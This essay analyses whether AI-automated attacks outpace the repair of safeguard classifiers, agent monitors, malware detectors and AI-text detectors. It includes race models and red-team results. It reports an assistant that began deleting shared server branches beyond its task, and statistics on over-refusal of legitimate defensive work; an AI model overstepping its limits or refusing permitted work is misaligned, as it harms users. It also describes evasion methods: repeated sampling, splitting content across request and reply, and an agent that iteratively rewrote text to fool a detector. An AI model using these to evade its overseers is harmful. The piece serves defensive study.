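# Whether AI-automated attackers outpace human-speed defence of filters, monitors and detectors

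## What protective systems do and how they are tested

Companies that run AI models, email services and computer networks use automated systems to protect them from misuse. Some of these systems refuse requests, some watch what a program does and stop it, and some label files or text, for example as "malware" or "written by a machine". Engineers train or tune them on known attacks, release them, and repair them when somebody gets past. This routine developed when attackers were human and needed hours or weeks to devise and test an attack. AI models can now write candidate attacks, try them, read the responses and try again, cheaply and around the clock. Defenders can use the same models to find holes and help close them, so it is unclear which side gains more.

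### Filters, monitors and detectors

A filter blocks requests or replies that break a policy. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When the checks flag a request, such as one for help building malware, a less capable model usually answers instead. The checks also flag harmless requests. In launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

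A monitor checks what an AI system does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of those prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second model acts as a monitor and checks each risky action before it runs. Anthropic designed it for cases like one in its incident log, where a user asked the assistant to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project) and it began deleting the shared copies on the server. The company announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers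 caught 13.6% of the commands, while the monitor caught 89%.

A detector labels content and leaves someone else to act on the label. Despite its name, a spam filter is a familiar example, because its job is to label email. Antivirus programs do the same for malware, and some schools use detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote an essay. Detectors have long had adversaries. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first demonstrated attacks on machine-learned spam filters to 2004.

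### What attackers want and what they can see

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to a long chain of questions and cannot check them, so a method that works nearly every time is far more useful than one lucky answer.

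In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads on someone's behalf, such as a web page or an email. These instructions are meant to override what the user or developer asked. The user is often the victim. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might forward private messages to a stranger.

Attackers also differ in access. Those with white-box access can see a model's internal values and calculate how to alter an input to change the model's verdict. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the responses, as any customer can. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and also describe "gray-box" cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's general design but not its parameters.

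### How a safeguard classifier works

The checks on Fable 5 are safeguard classifiers, separate models that read an AI system's inputs or outputs and block those that break a policy. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe how to build one. The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of rules that sets out permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules would permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes large numbers of requests and replies of both kinds. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and another model, given descriptions of known techniques, writes further attacks. Engineers then train a language model on the labelled examples, mixed with ordinary harmless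 conversations so that it does not learn to block everything.

In their design one classifier reads the request and another reads the reply while the main model is still writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the output classifier estimates the probability

p(harmful | text so far)

that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. Somebody has to choose that threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits.

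Running a second large model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so newer systems work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks a weighted sum of values the main model has already computed, which adds very little computation. Only the traffic that looks suspicious, about 5.5%, goes on to a full classifier.

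### Missed attacks and false alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and blocks more innocent people. Anthropic's figures for the first version of auto mode show the exchange directly. A fast first check, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second check reviewed everything the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates rest on only 52 recorded incidents, so they are rough.)

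Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate blocks many harmless requests on a popular service. Suppose the rate is 0.5% and the service receives ten million harmless requests a day. The filter blocks 50,000 of them. If the service also receives 1,000 harmful requests that day and the filter catches 950, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though it classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly.

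This is why robustness alone is a poor measure of a defence. The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Their next version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. At ten million requests a day, those rates would mean about 4.4 million, 38,000 and 5,000 refusals respectively, though some would presumably be correct.

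An average refusal rate also hides large differences between defensive tasks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges between AI models and student teams defending live networks in a US competition, who were legitimate users doing work that the safeguards exist to support. The models refused 12.2% of the exchanges overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack and none of those about reading logs. Vocabulary explained much of this pattern, as a refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

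A company may deliberately accept false alarms. Anthropic expected many on biology questions when it launched Fable 5, but judged misuse the greater danger. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. A defender in a hurry can nearly always respond to a new attack by blocking more, but this also blocks more harmless requests.

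### Why known attacks make a poor test

A protective system has to catch whatever an adversary tries next. Nobody has a sample of those future attacks, so engineers train and test the system on known ones. Good test results may not last, because attackers change their methods to get past the system. A program that tells cats from dogs doesn't face such opponents, so its developer can test it on held-back photographs and expect similar results next month. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak opponents but were soon broken by stronger attacks.

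There are theoretical reasons to expect this to continue. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there is a prompt that will bring out that behaviour. Neither result shows how much effort it takes to find the prompt. A defence that is breakable in principle can therefore still be useful if the search takes more effort than attackers are willing to make, but automation threatens to reduce that effort.

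A fixed test set is a list of attacks that researchers collect once and reuse to score defences. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they make defences look stronger than they are. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts held back from training, the improved system of Sharma and colleagues refused over 95%, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. An adaptive attack is one that somebody develops against a particular defence, using its responses. When Anthropic invited people to attack a later build of the same two-classifier design, they found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate. The two results are compatible, because the fixed set measures how many known attacks still work, while the live test gives some idea of how long it takes to find a new one. Adaptive attacks have since broken twelve published defences, several of which had looked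 close to unbeatable on fixed tests.

The usual yardstick in such tests, the attack success rate, needs care as well. It can mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of goals (distinct forbidden requests) that an attacker reaches after any number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far apart these can be. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a chance of

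1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

of working at least once in 392 tries. They took the number from a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries at each goal and its rival a single one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. In an experiment of their own they sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model with a reputation for caution. An earlier study had reported 31% success on a single try. With 50 tries each, and replies set to vary widely, the figure was 83%. Nobody had designed an attack; they had just kept asking, which costs a machine very little.

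The judge matters too, since another AI model often decides whether an attack has worked. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, then the reported rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems succeed exactly half the time. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is correct on 80% of the replies from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

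### Release, breach, repair

Anthropic's classifiers have publicly gone through several rounds of attack and redesign. The 2025 design examined requests and replies separately, and testers found attacks that made each look harmless on its own. The engineers switched to a classifier that reads each reply together with its request, but red-teamers still found one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The next version had two stages and used less compute, and expert attackers broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then built the system with the low-compute first check, and about 1,700 hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak. Serious breaches fell from about 19 per million attempts on the 2025 design to 5 on the newest, though the last figure is based on a single breach.

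Auto mode went through a shorter round of testing, a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. After the change, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

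Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government restricted the model's export, and it was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine considered the breach minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The three-week absence reflects politics as well as engineering. The model returned with a new classifier that, Anthropic acknowledged, flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

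Each turn of this cycle has two periods. The valid period runs from the release of a defence until attackers first have a working attack on it. The repair time runs from then until the defender releases a fix, including any time before the defender learns of the breach. Faster attacks leave a defence open to attack for a larger share of the time if they shorten the valid period by a larger factor than defenders can shorten the repair time. If automation halves both, the defence is open for the same share of the time as before, but breaches come twice as often. If automation cuts the valid period from months to days while a repair still takes weeks, the defence is open most of the time.

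## How long a defence stays valid: a simple model of the race

Let V be the average valid period and R the average repair time. A full cycle of release, breach and repair lasts V + R, and attackers have a working attack for R of it. Over many cycles, the share of time that the system is exposed is therefore

E = R/(V + R).

Suppose attackers working by hand need 90 days to break a defence, and its owner needs 10 days to notice and release a fix. The system is exposed for 10 days in every 100. If automation cuts the attackers' 90 days to 3 and the owner still needs 10, the exposed share rises to 10/13, or 77%. The table uses illustrative figures to show how much faster repairs must become to bring that share back to 10%.

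| | V (days) | R (days) | Share of time exposed | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair at human speed | 90 | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| Attack 30 times faster | 3 | 10 | 77% | 28 |
| Attack 30 times faster, repair 10 times faster | 3 | 1 | 25% | 91 |
| Both 30 times faster | 3 | 1/3 | 10% | 110 |

E also equals 1/(1 + V/R), so it depends only on the ratio of V to R. When V is nine times R, the exposed share is 10%, whether the periods last months or hours, so speeding up both sides equally doesn't change it. If only repair gets faster, breaches become more frequent, because attackers start working on the next one sooner.

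R has to be an average over all breaches, including those that nobody notices for months. Suppose V is 3 days and the owner fixes nine breaches in ten within 8 hours but overlooks the tenth for a year. The average repair time is then almost 37 days, and the system is exposed 92% of the time. Ordinary software has this problem. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) found that patching times in a dataset of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source programs have a heavy tail, meaning some flaws stay open far longer than the rest.

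Repair also has several stages, and automation may speed up only one of them. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, used historical delays to model the race between patches and exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). In their model, if machines could write both instantly, 30% more computers would be exposed a hundred days after a flaw became public than without the technology, because owners would still be slow to install the patches.

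### Several weaknesses at once

The first formula assumes that attackers find one weakness and stop looking until the owner fixes it. In reality many groups search in parallel. If they find new weaknesses at a rate of λ a day and each stays open for R days on average, the average number open at any time is λR. If the finds also come at random and independently of one another, the chance that at least one is open is

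1 − exp(−λR).

If λ is set to 1/V in the example, λR is 0.11 at human speed and the chance that at least one weakness is open is 10.5%, about the same as under the first formula. When attacks are 30 times faster, an average of 3.3 weaknesses are open at once and the chance rises to 96%, compared with 77% under the first formula. Against those faster attacks, repairing 10 times faster lowers the chance to 28%, and repairing 30 times faster returns it to 10.5%. Speeding up attacks and repairs equally therefore still leaves the chance unchanged, but a defender who falls behind does worse than the first formula predicts.

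This version assumes that every weakness gets attention at once, however many are open. Suppose instead that one team handles them in turn and takes a day for each on average, with some random variation. If a new weakness arrives every two days on average, an average of one is open at a time. If nine arrive every ten days, an average of nine are open, and each stays open for ten days on average. If one arrives each day, the backlog grows without limit. Defenders who use AI to find their own flaws can lengthen this queue themselves. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates company networks with limited repair capacity and concludes that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence.

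Yun and colleagues found another reason that speeding up attack and defence equally can be harmful. In their model, a patch and an exploit race for each open flaw. When they sped up the arrival of flaws, the writing of exploits and the patching by the same factor, successful exploits could increase by more than that factor. Ten times as many races at unchanged odds would produce ten times as many successful exploits. The increase can be larger because, as the backlog grows, the defender has to spread a limited patching budget over more flaws, while attackers have more targets.

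### How much harm an open hour does

The damage from a given exposure depends on how much attackers can do per hour. An attacker who needs a week to make use of a breach gains nothing from an 8-hour window. But if automation lets attackers do 30 times as much per hour, the last row of the table represents 30 times the harm of the first, though both show 10% exposure. The number of breaches matters more when the damage is quick and permanent, as when somebody copies a database. If a defender suffers 110 such thefts a year, closing each hole within hours does little to reduce the harm.

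Short windows help when harm builds up slowly. Suppose each window starts with one attacker who has a working method, and the number using it doubles every two days as word spreads. A single 10-day window gives attackers about 89 attacker-days of use. Thirty 8-hour windows, also 10 days in total, give them about 11. This advantage disappears if word also spreads 30 times faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models such growth and finds that the average number of exploits per flaw can become infinite, because a few long-lived flaws attract enormous numbers of attackers. To prevent this, defenders must both discover and patch flaws faster than the number of attackers grows.

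Attackers also seem to leave many openings unused, though some attacks may go undetected. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's public ledger lists 1,611 software flaws found by its AI. Of these, 126 have entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, and researchers have confirmed that attackers exploited one.

### Who finds a weakness first

A defender who finds a weakness before any attacker does can close it without a breach. Suppose each side's chance of finding a particular weakness in the next hour does not depend on how long it has already searched. Search times then follow an exponential distribution. If the defender finds that weakness at rate μ and attackers find it at rate λ (now a rate for one weakness, not for all of them), and the two search independently, the defender gets there first with probability

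μ/(μ + λ).

A defender who searches four times as fast as the attackers wins the race to find a given weakness 80% of the time. If there are ten such weaknesses, the chance of winning all ten races is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have even odds of winning all ten, the defender must search 14 times as fast as the attackers, and for 90% odds, 94 times as fast. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) recounts an early form of this argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson, who reasoned that the attacker has the advantage when a system has many hard-to-find flaws, because finding one is easier than finding them all. The argument applies with some force to AI safeguards, because an attacker may need only one universal jailbreak.

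The defender also has to release the fix before attackers find the weakness. If that takes R days, the chance of success falls to

μ/(μ + λ) × exp(−λR).

If the defender takes 10 days on average to find a weakness, attackers take 40, and a fix takes 10, the defender has an 80% chance of finding a given weakness first but only a 62% chance of also fixing it before attackers find it. The chance of doing so for all ten weaknesses is below 1%. Repair that starts only after a breach can't improve these odds. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats searching for weaknesses and repairing breaches as separate investments, and shows that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

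These results depend heavily on luck in the search. If both sides found weaknesses in the same predictable order, a defender who was four times as fast and started at the same moment would find them all first, and finding ten first would be no harder than finding one first. People have long disputed how closely real searches overlap. When Rescorla's paper appeared, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in long experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had received too little study.

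### Whether weaknesses run out

In the long run, much depends on whether the defender can exhaust the supply of weaknesses. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether software flaws are dense or sparse. Dan Geer, in a text from the same year in the *Dailydave mailing list archives*, explained that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand.

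Rescorla had looked for signs of depletion ten years earlier, in a public index of flaws. If the supply were running down, people should find fewer flaws in a given release as it ages. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, the rate of discovery showed no significant decline. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerates depletion, and still got a half-life of 2.5 years in one part of the paper and 3.5 in another. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case attackers would almost never have rediscovered a given flaw, and announcing it would mostly have helped them. But nobody had measured how hard people were searching, and more effort could have hidden a shrinking supply. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability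 Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did find depletion in the operating system OpenBSD, though a later analysis of more data showed that it started later and went more slowly than first estimated.

Two equal searches give a rough estimate of the supply. If the first finds n₁ weaknesses, somebody removes them, and the second finds n₂, then the original number was about

n₁²/(n₁ − n₂).

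HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* credits the method to Geer and gives an example in which the first search finds 80 weaknesses and the second finds 60, which implies there were 320 at the start. If the second search had found 79, the estimate would be 6,400, so a little noise can change the estimate greatly. The method also assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If the easy ones are found first, it underestimates how many hard ones remain.

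Searchers differ in how soon they run dry. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of flaws that a searcher finds per week, after t weeks, as

C × t^(−α),

where C is the initial pace and α measures how quickly it falls. If α is above 1, the total is finite. If it is below 1, the finds slow down but never stop. Basic fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs to make it crash, have an α between 2 and 4. For crowds of people hunting bugs for rewards it is about 0.4. Using Lohn and Jackson's estimates of C, a fuzzer with an α of 3 would find about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within three months. The crowd would find about 100 in a year and more than 400 in ten.

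They concluded that making a fuzzer faster helps defenders, who can exhaust its finds before they release the software, but that a more inventive searcher may do more harm than good because it keeps finding new flaws. AI models may well be both faster and more inventive. Exhausting a fuzzer's finds also leaves any flaws that a fuzzer can't find. Likewise, a defender whose automated red-teaming stops finding attacks has learned more about what that red-teamer can find than about what a better one could.

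### How much one fix closes

The number of possible attacks on an AI model is finite but too large for any company to block them one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually block every attack in a finite set of N, provided that each unrepaired attack has at least a probability ε of being found in each round of testing, that repairs work, and that later changes do not undo them. The expected number of rounds is at most N/ε. With a thousand attacks and an ε of 1%, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. With 10⁹⁴ texts, ε would be close to zero unless testing and repair dealt with whole families of attacks at a time.

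Suppose 30 equally hard weaknesses remain and attackers need 90 days on average to find the first one. If automation makes their search 30 times as fast, the valid period falls to 3 days. To get back to 90 days by closing weaknesses alone, the defender has to close 29 of the 30. That takes 29 repairs if each closes one weakness, but only six if each closes five. A fix that blocks one wording of a jailbreak but not its paraphrases barely lengthens the valid period, however quickly the defender releases it.

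Some repairs also work against attacks other than the ones that prompted them, as Anthropic's change to its auto-mode monitor did. But the changed monitor missed a few attacks that the old one had caught, so the condition that repairs last does not fully hold in practice.

New weaknesses also keep appearing, because longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks grows without end, a defender can eventually block each particular attack and still be vulnerable to at least one at every moment. An attacker who is willing to use any weakness can always look for the newest one.

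### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens as both sides invest more. Their cyber model counts zero-days, flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Of N flaws the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently. The expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Take 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. The sides are equal throughout, yet more searching first helps the attacker and later the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

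The model leaves out new flaws and treats any flaw the defender knows about as harmless, so it overstates the security of defenders who patch slowly. It also assumes that defenders search harder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that organisations that invest little in security do not, so attackers with better tools gain on them.

Some defences never reach the stage at which growth helps them. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a likely example. Every interceptor can miss, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. A filter that misses a fixed share of attacks has the same weakness. If it misses 0.1%, a thousand attempts produce one success on average and a million produce a thousand, even if the company checks every attempt.

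Opinions differ on how AI changes this balance. A 2025 review of the arguments by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn and Jackson's report, found no single answer. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that defenders probably have more to gain from automation than attackers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 essay, also favours defenders in the long run but predicts that 2026 and 2027 will be rough, because each published patch reveals a flaw to attackers before everyone has installed the fix. It includes a guess that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed.

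In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, that isn't yet enough for safety. If both sides independently find 75 of 100 flaws, the attacker has about 19 zero-days, twice as many as when each found 10. If only the defender has the better tool and the attacker still finds 10, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days. Attackers who use the same AI model as the defender would probably find many of the same flaws, and this overlap would leave them with fewer zero-days.

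## How quickly malware, spam and AI-text detectors go out of date

Malware writers automated the production of new variants decades before AI models could write code. Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes that analysts had taken from captured viruses, so they missed new copies that no longer contained those bytes. By 1990 virus writers had released polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code each time they spread. Graham Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* describes early "mutation engines" that less skilled authors could plug into their own viruses. Antivirus makers responded with software that let a suspicious program decrypt itself before scanning it.

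Attackers later moved the engine out of the virus and onto their own servers, where analysts could not take it apart. The Storm worm, which spread by email from 2007, had more than 40,000 variants, according to Computerwoche's *RSA*. Attackers sent them out in short bursts, and a variant had often stopped circulating by the time a vendor released a signature for it. SC Magazine described this kind of malware as the most popular type spread by email.

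Defenders then automated too. VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus programs and shares the verdicts, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). Security companies also trained classifiers on features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, so that one classifier could catch many variants. Email providers similarly retrained their spam filters on messages that users reported.

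Classifiers also go out of date. According to *Trident* (2026), the predominant remedy is to have experts label a selection of new samples at regular intervals and then retrain the classifier. The paper adds that malware developers often test their programs against public scanners before release. Automation gave defenders a great many samples, but deciding which ones were malicious remained slow. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that antivirus programs' verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle.

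### Testing in time order

Before 2018, many published malware classifiers looked close to perfect. The usual score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Some papers on malware classifiers reported an F1 of 0.99, but researchers commonly shuffled apps from all years together before dividing them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families, so a shuffled training set usually contains relatives of everything in the test set, including the newest families. A deployed classifier has to detect new families without having trained on any of their members.

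Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps. Malware and harmless apps must come from the same period, or the classifier may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% for Android, because precision rises when there are fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study, gives an example in which the same classifier scored 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were.

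When Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to two well-known Android malware classifiers, Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and the other's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Kan and colleagues tested Drebin over the four years after training. Its score averaged 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. A deep-learning version did no better overall.

Two newer datasets extend the record to 2025. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains about a million apps. Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps whose behaviour they could also record while the apps ran. The table shows how one classifier from each study performed without retraining.

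| Study | Training years | F1 with little or no time gap | F1 on later apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | 2014 | 0.91 | 0.58 (2015–16) |
| Kan and colleagues | 2014 | 0.85 | 0.50 (2015–18) |
| Haque and colleagues | 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.59 (2016–17), 0.47 (2018–25) |
| Kamol and colleagues | 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 (2016–17), 0.36 (2018–25) |

The four studies agree closely, but they all drew their apps from the same archive, AndroZoo, so they are not independent confirmations.

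An ageing classifier mostly fails by missing malware. In the study by Haque and colleagues, the share of malware missed rose from 1.7% to 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–25, while false alarms became slightly rarer. A company that watched only for complaints about blocked apps would not notice the decline. F1 dropped sharply in 2017 and 2024 and partly recovered in between. Some of each drop may come from the data, because malware samples were scarce in both years. Scarcity lowers F1 even if the classifier works as well as before, but it doesn't affect the share of malware missed.

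Malware detectors seem to go out of date faster on Android than elsewhere. Kan and colleagues trained a Windows classifier on three months of files from 2017, and it averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months, even though the 2018 files were deliberately chosen to include more malware that was hard to detect. A classifier for malicious PDFs averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, but that may be too short a time to show ageing.

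### How much retraining restores

Kan and colleagues also retrained Drebin every month on all the apps that had appeared so far. This raised Drebin's four-year average from 0.50 to 0.79, but would have required someone to label 201,490 apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand, so each month's apps would take 52 days to label.

Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps about which the classifier was least certain took about half a day's work and raised the average to 0.63, nearly half of the improvement that full labelling gave. Labelling 25% took 13 days' work a month and raised the average to 0.76. The study had about 4,200 new apps a month, however, so a service that receives millions of files would need far more labels to cover the same share.

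Retraining restores less of a detector's performance over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues tested two methods, each with 400 new labels a month. The better one scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016–17 and 0.71 on those from 2018–25. The other fell to 0.21.

Language models may reduce the need for retraining. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps. A system of language-model agents, with no training on malware samples for the task, stayed between 87% and 92%. But its language model had probably learned from text written after 2021, which may have included descriptions of the malware in the test. That would break the rule that training data must predate the test data, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a system would detect future malware.

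### Natural drift and deliberate evasion

A detector can go out of date without anyone trying to evade it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reports three kinds of change in malware. Malware writers fix bugs and add functions, new compilers and software libraries change the resulting files, and some writers disguise their code to get past detectors. Only the third is a response to detectors. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for spam, between drift caused by new campaigns and spammers' deliberate efforts to get past filters.

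The Android scores in the table combine all these causes. Changes in harmless apps suggest that natural drift is large, because the developers of those apps have no reason to hide from malware detectors. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, particularly in how their functions call one another. Haque and colleagues had suggested that harmless apps were more consistent than malware, because false alarms stayed rare. But false alarms can stay rare even when harmless apps change a great deal, as long as the apps don't come to look like malware.

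Retraining a detector more often reduces its exposure to natural drift, such as the changes that come with Android updates, because Google doesn't design those updates to defeat malware classifiers. But an attacker who is trying to evade the detector can start working on each retrained version as soon as it appears.

### New language models

Detectors of AI-written text can go out of date even when nobody is trying to evade them, because a new language model's style may differ from anything in their training data. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram, a leading commercial detector, on scientific abstracts that GPT 5.4 had rewritten. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, but after GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, it labelled only 34% of the abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written. An update in May greatly improved its performance. Pangram's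 own tests in March had found a 99.5% detection rate for GPT 5.4. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest that their abstracts may have been unlike Pangram's training data in length or style.

Something similar happened with the next generation. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from mathematical papers, had AI models write replacements, and trained a detector that reads an image of the page. At a threshold allowing about 5 false alarms per 100,000 human passages, it caught 78% of proofs and 86% of ordinary prose from five leading models. Then OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the detection rates before and after Huang and colleagues added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Opus 5.5 to the training data.

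| New model | Type of passage | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Proofs | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prose | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proofs | 43% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prose | 27% | 60% |

The added passages made up only about 1.5% of the training data, so a partial repair needed little new data. The repair worked less well for a version of the detector that reads the text instead of the image, which went from 42% to 47% on Opus 5.5's prose. That difference could be chance, because each figure comes from about 100 passages. Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the new models' passages of either type, though its makers exclude mathematical prompts from their own evaluation.

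How well a detector works seems to depend on whether it has trained on similar text. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on more recent models, probably because its training data covered them well and contained few examples from the small, older models in the test. The drops above therefore don't show that newer models are inherently harder to detect.

Some detectors avoid this dependence by using general statistical signs of machine writing instead of labelled examples. These detectors can be steadier, but they are also weaker. *WaveDetect* (2026) compares detectors across successive versions of the same language models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one trained detector's score varied by up to 0.55, while the score of Binoculars, a statistical detector, varied by 0.08 around an average of 0.80. When Huang and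 colleagues allowed only one false alarm per thousand human passages, Binoculars caught fewer than 1% of the passages written by leading models.

### Automated rewriting

Paid "humanizer" services rewrite machine-written text to get past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after one such service had rewritten texts in the 2023–25 part of its sample, the detector Pangram gave them average AI scores of only 0.03 to 0.04. The correlation between Pangram's scores and those of a rival detector, GPTZero, also fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so checking the texts with both would not have settled whether they were machine-written.

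Ren and colleagues went further and automated the search for a rewriting method. Their AI coding agent could see a detector's verdicts but not its inner workings, and it revised its rewriting instructions until the results consistently passed as human. The old mutation engines produced variants without such feedback. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% on ordinary AI text to 27% on the rewritten text. The agent worked only on scientific abstracts, so the result is limited to them.

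They also tested whether retraining would help. After each round of attacks, they added the rewritten text from all rounds so far to the training data of a smaller detector of their own, and the agent then attacked the new version. The agent needed more attempts to evade later versions, but it succeeded against each of them. In the third round, the detector caught 49% of AI-written sentences.

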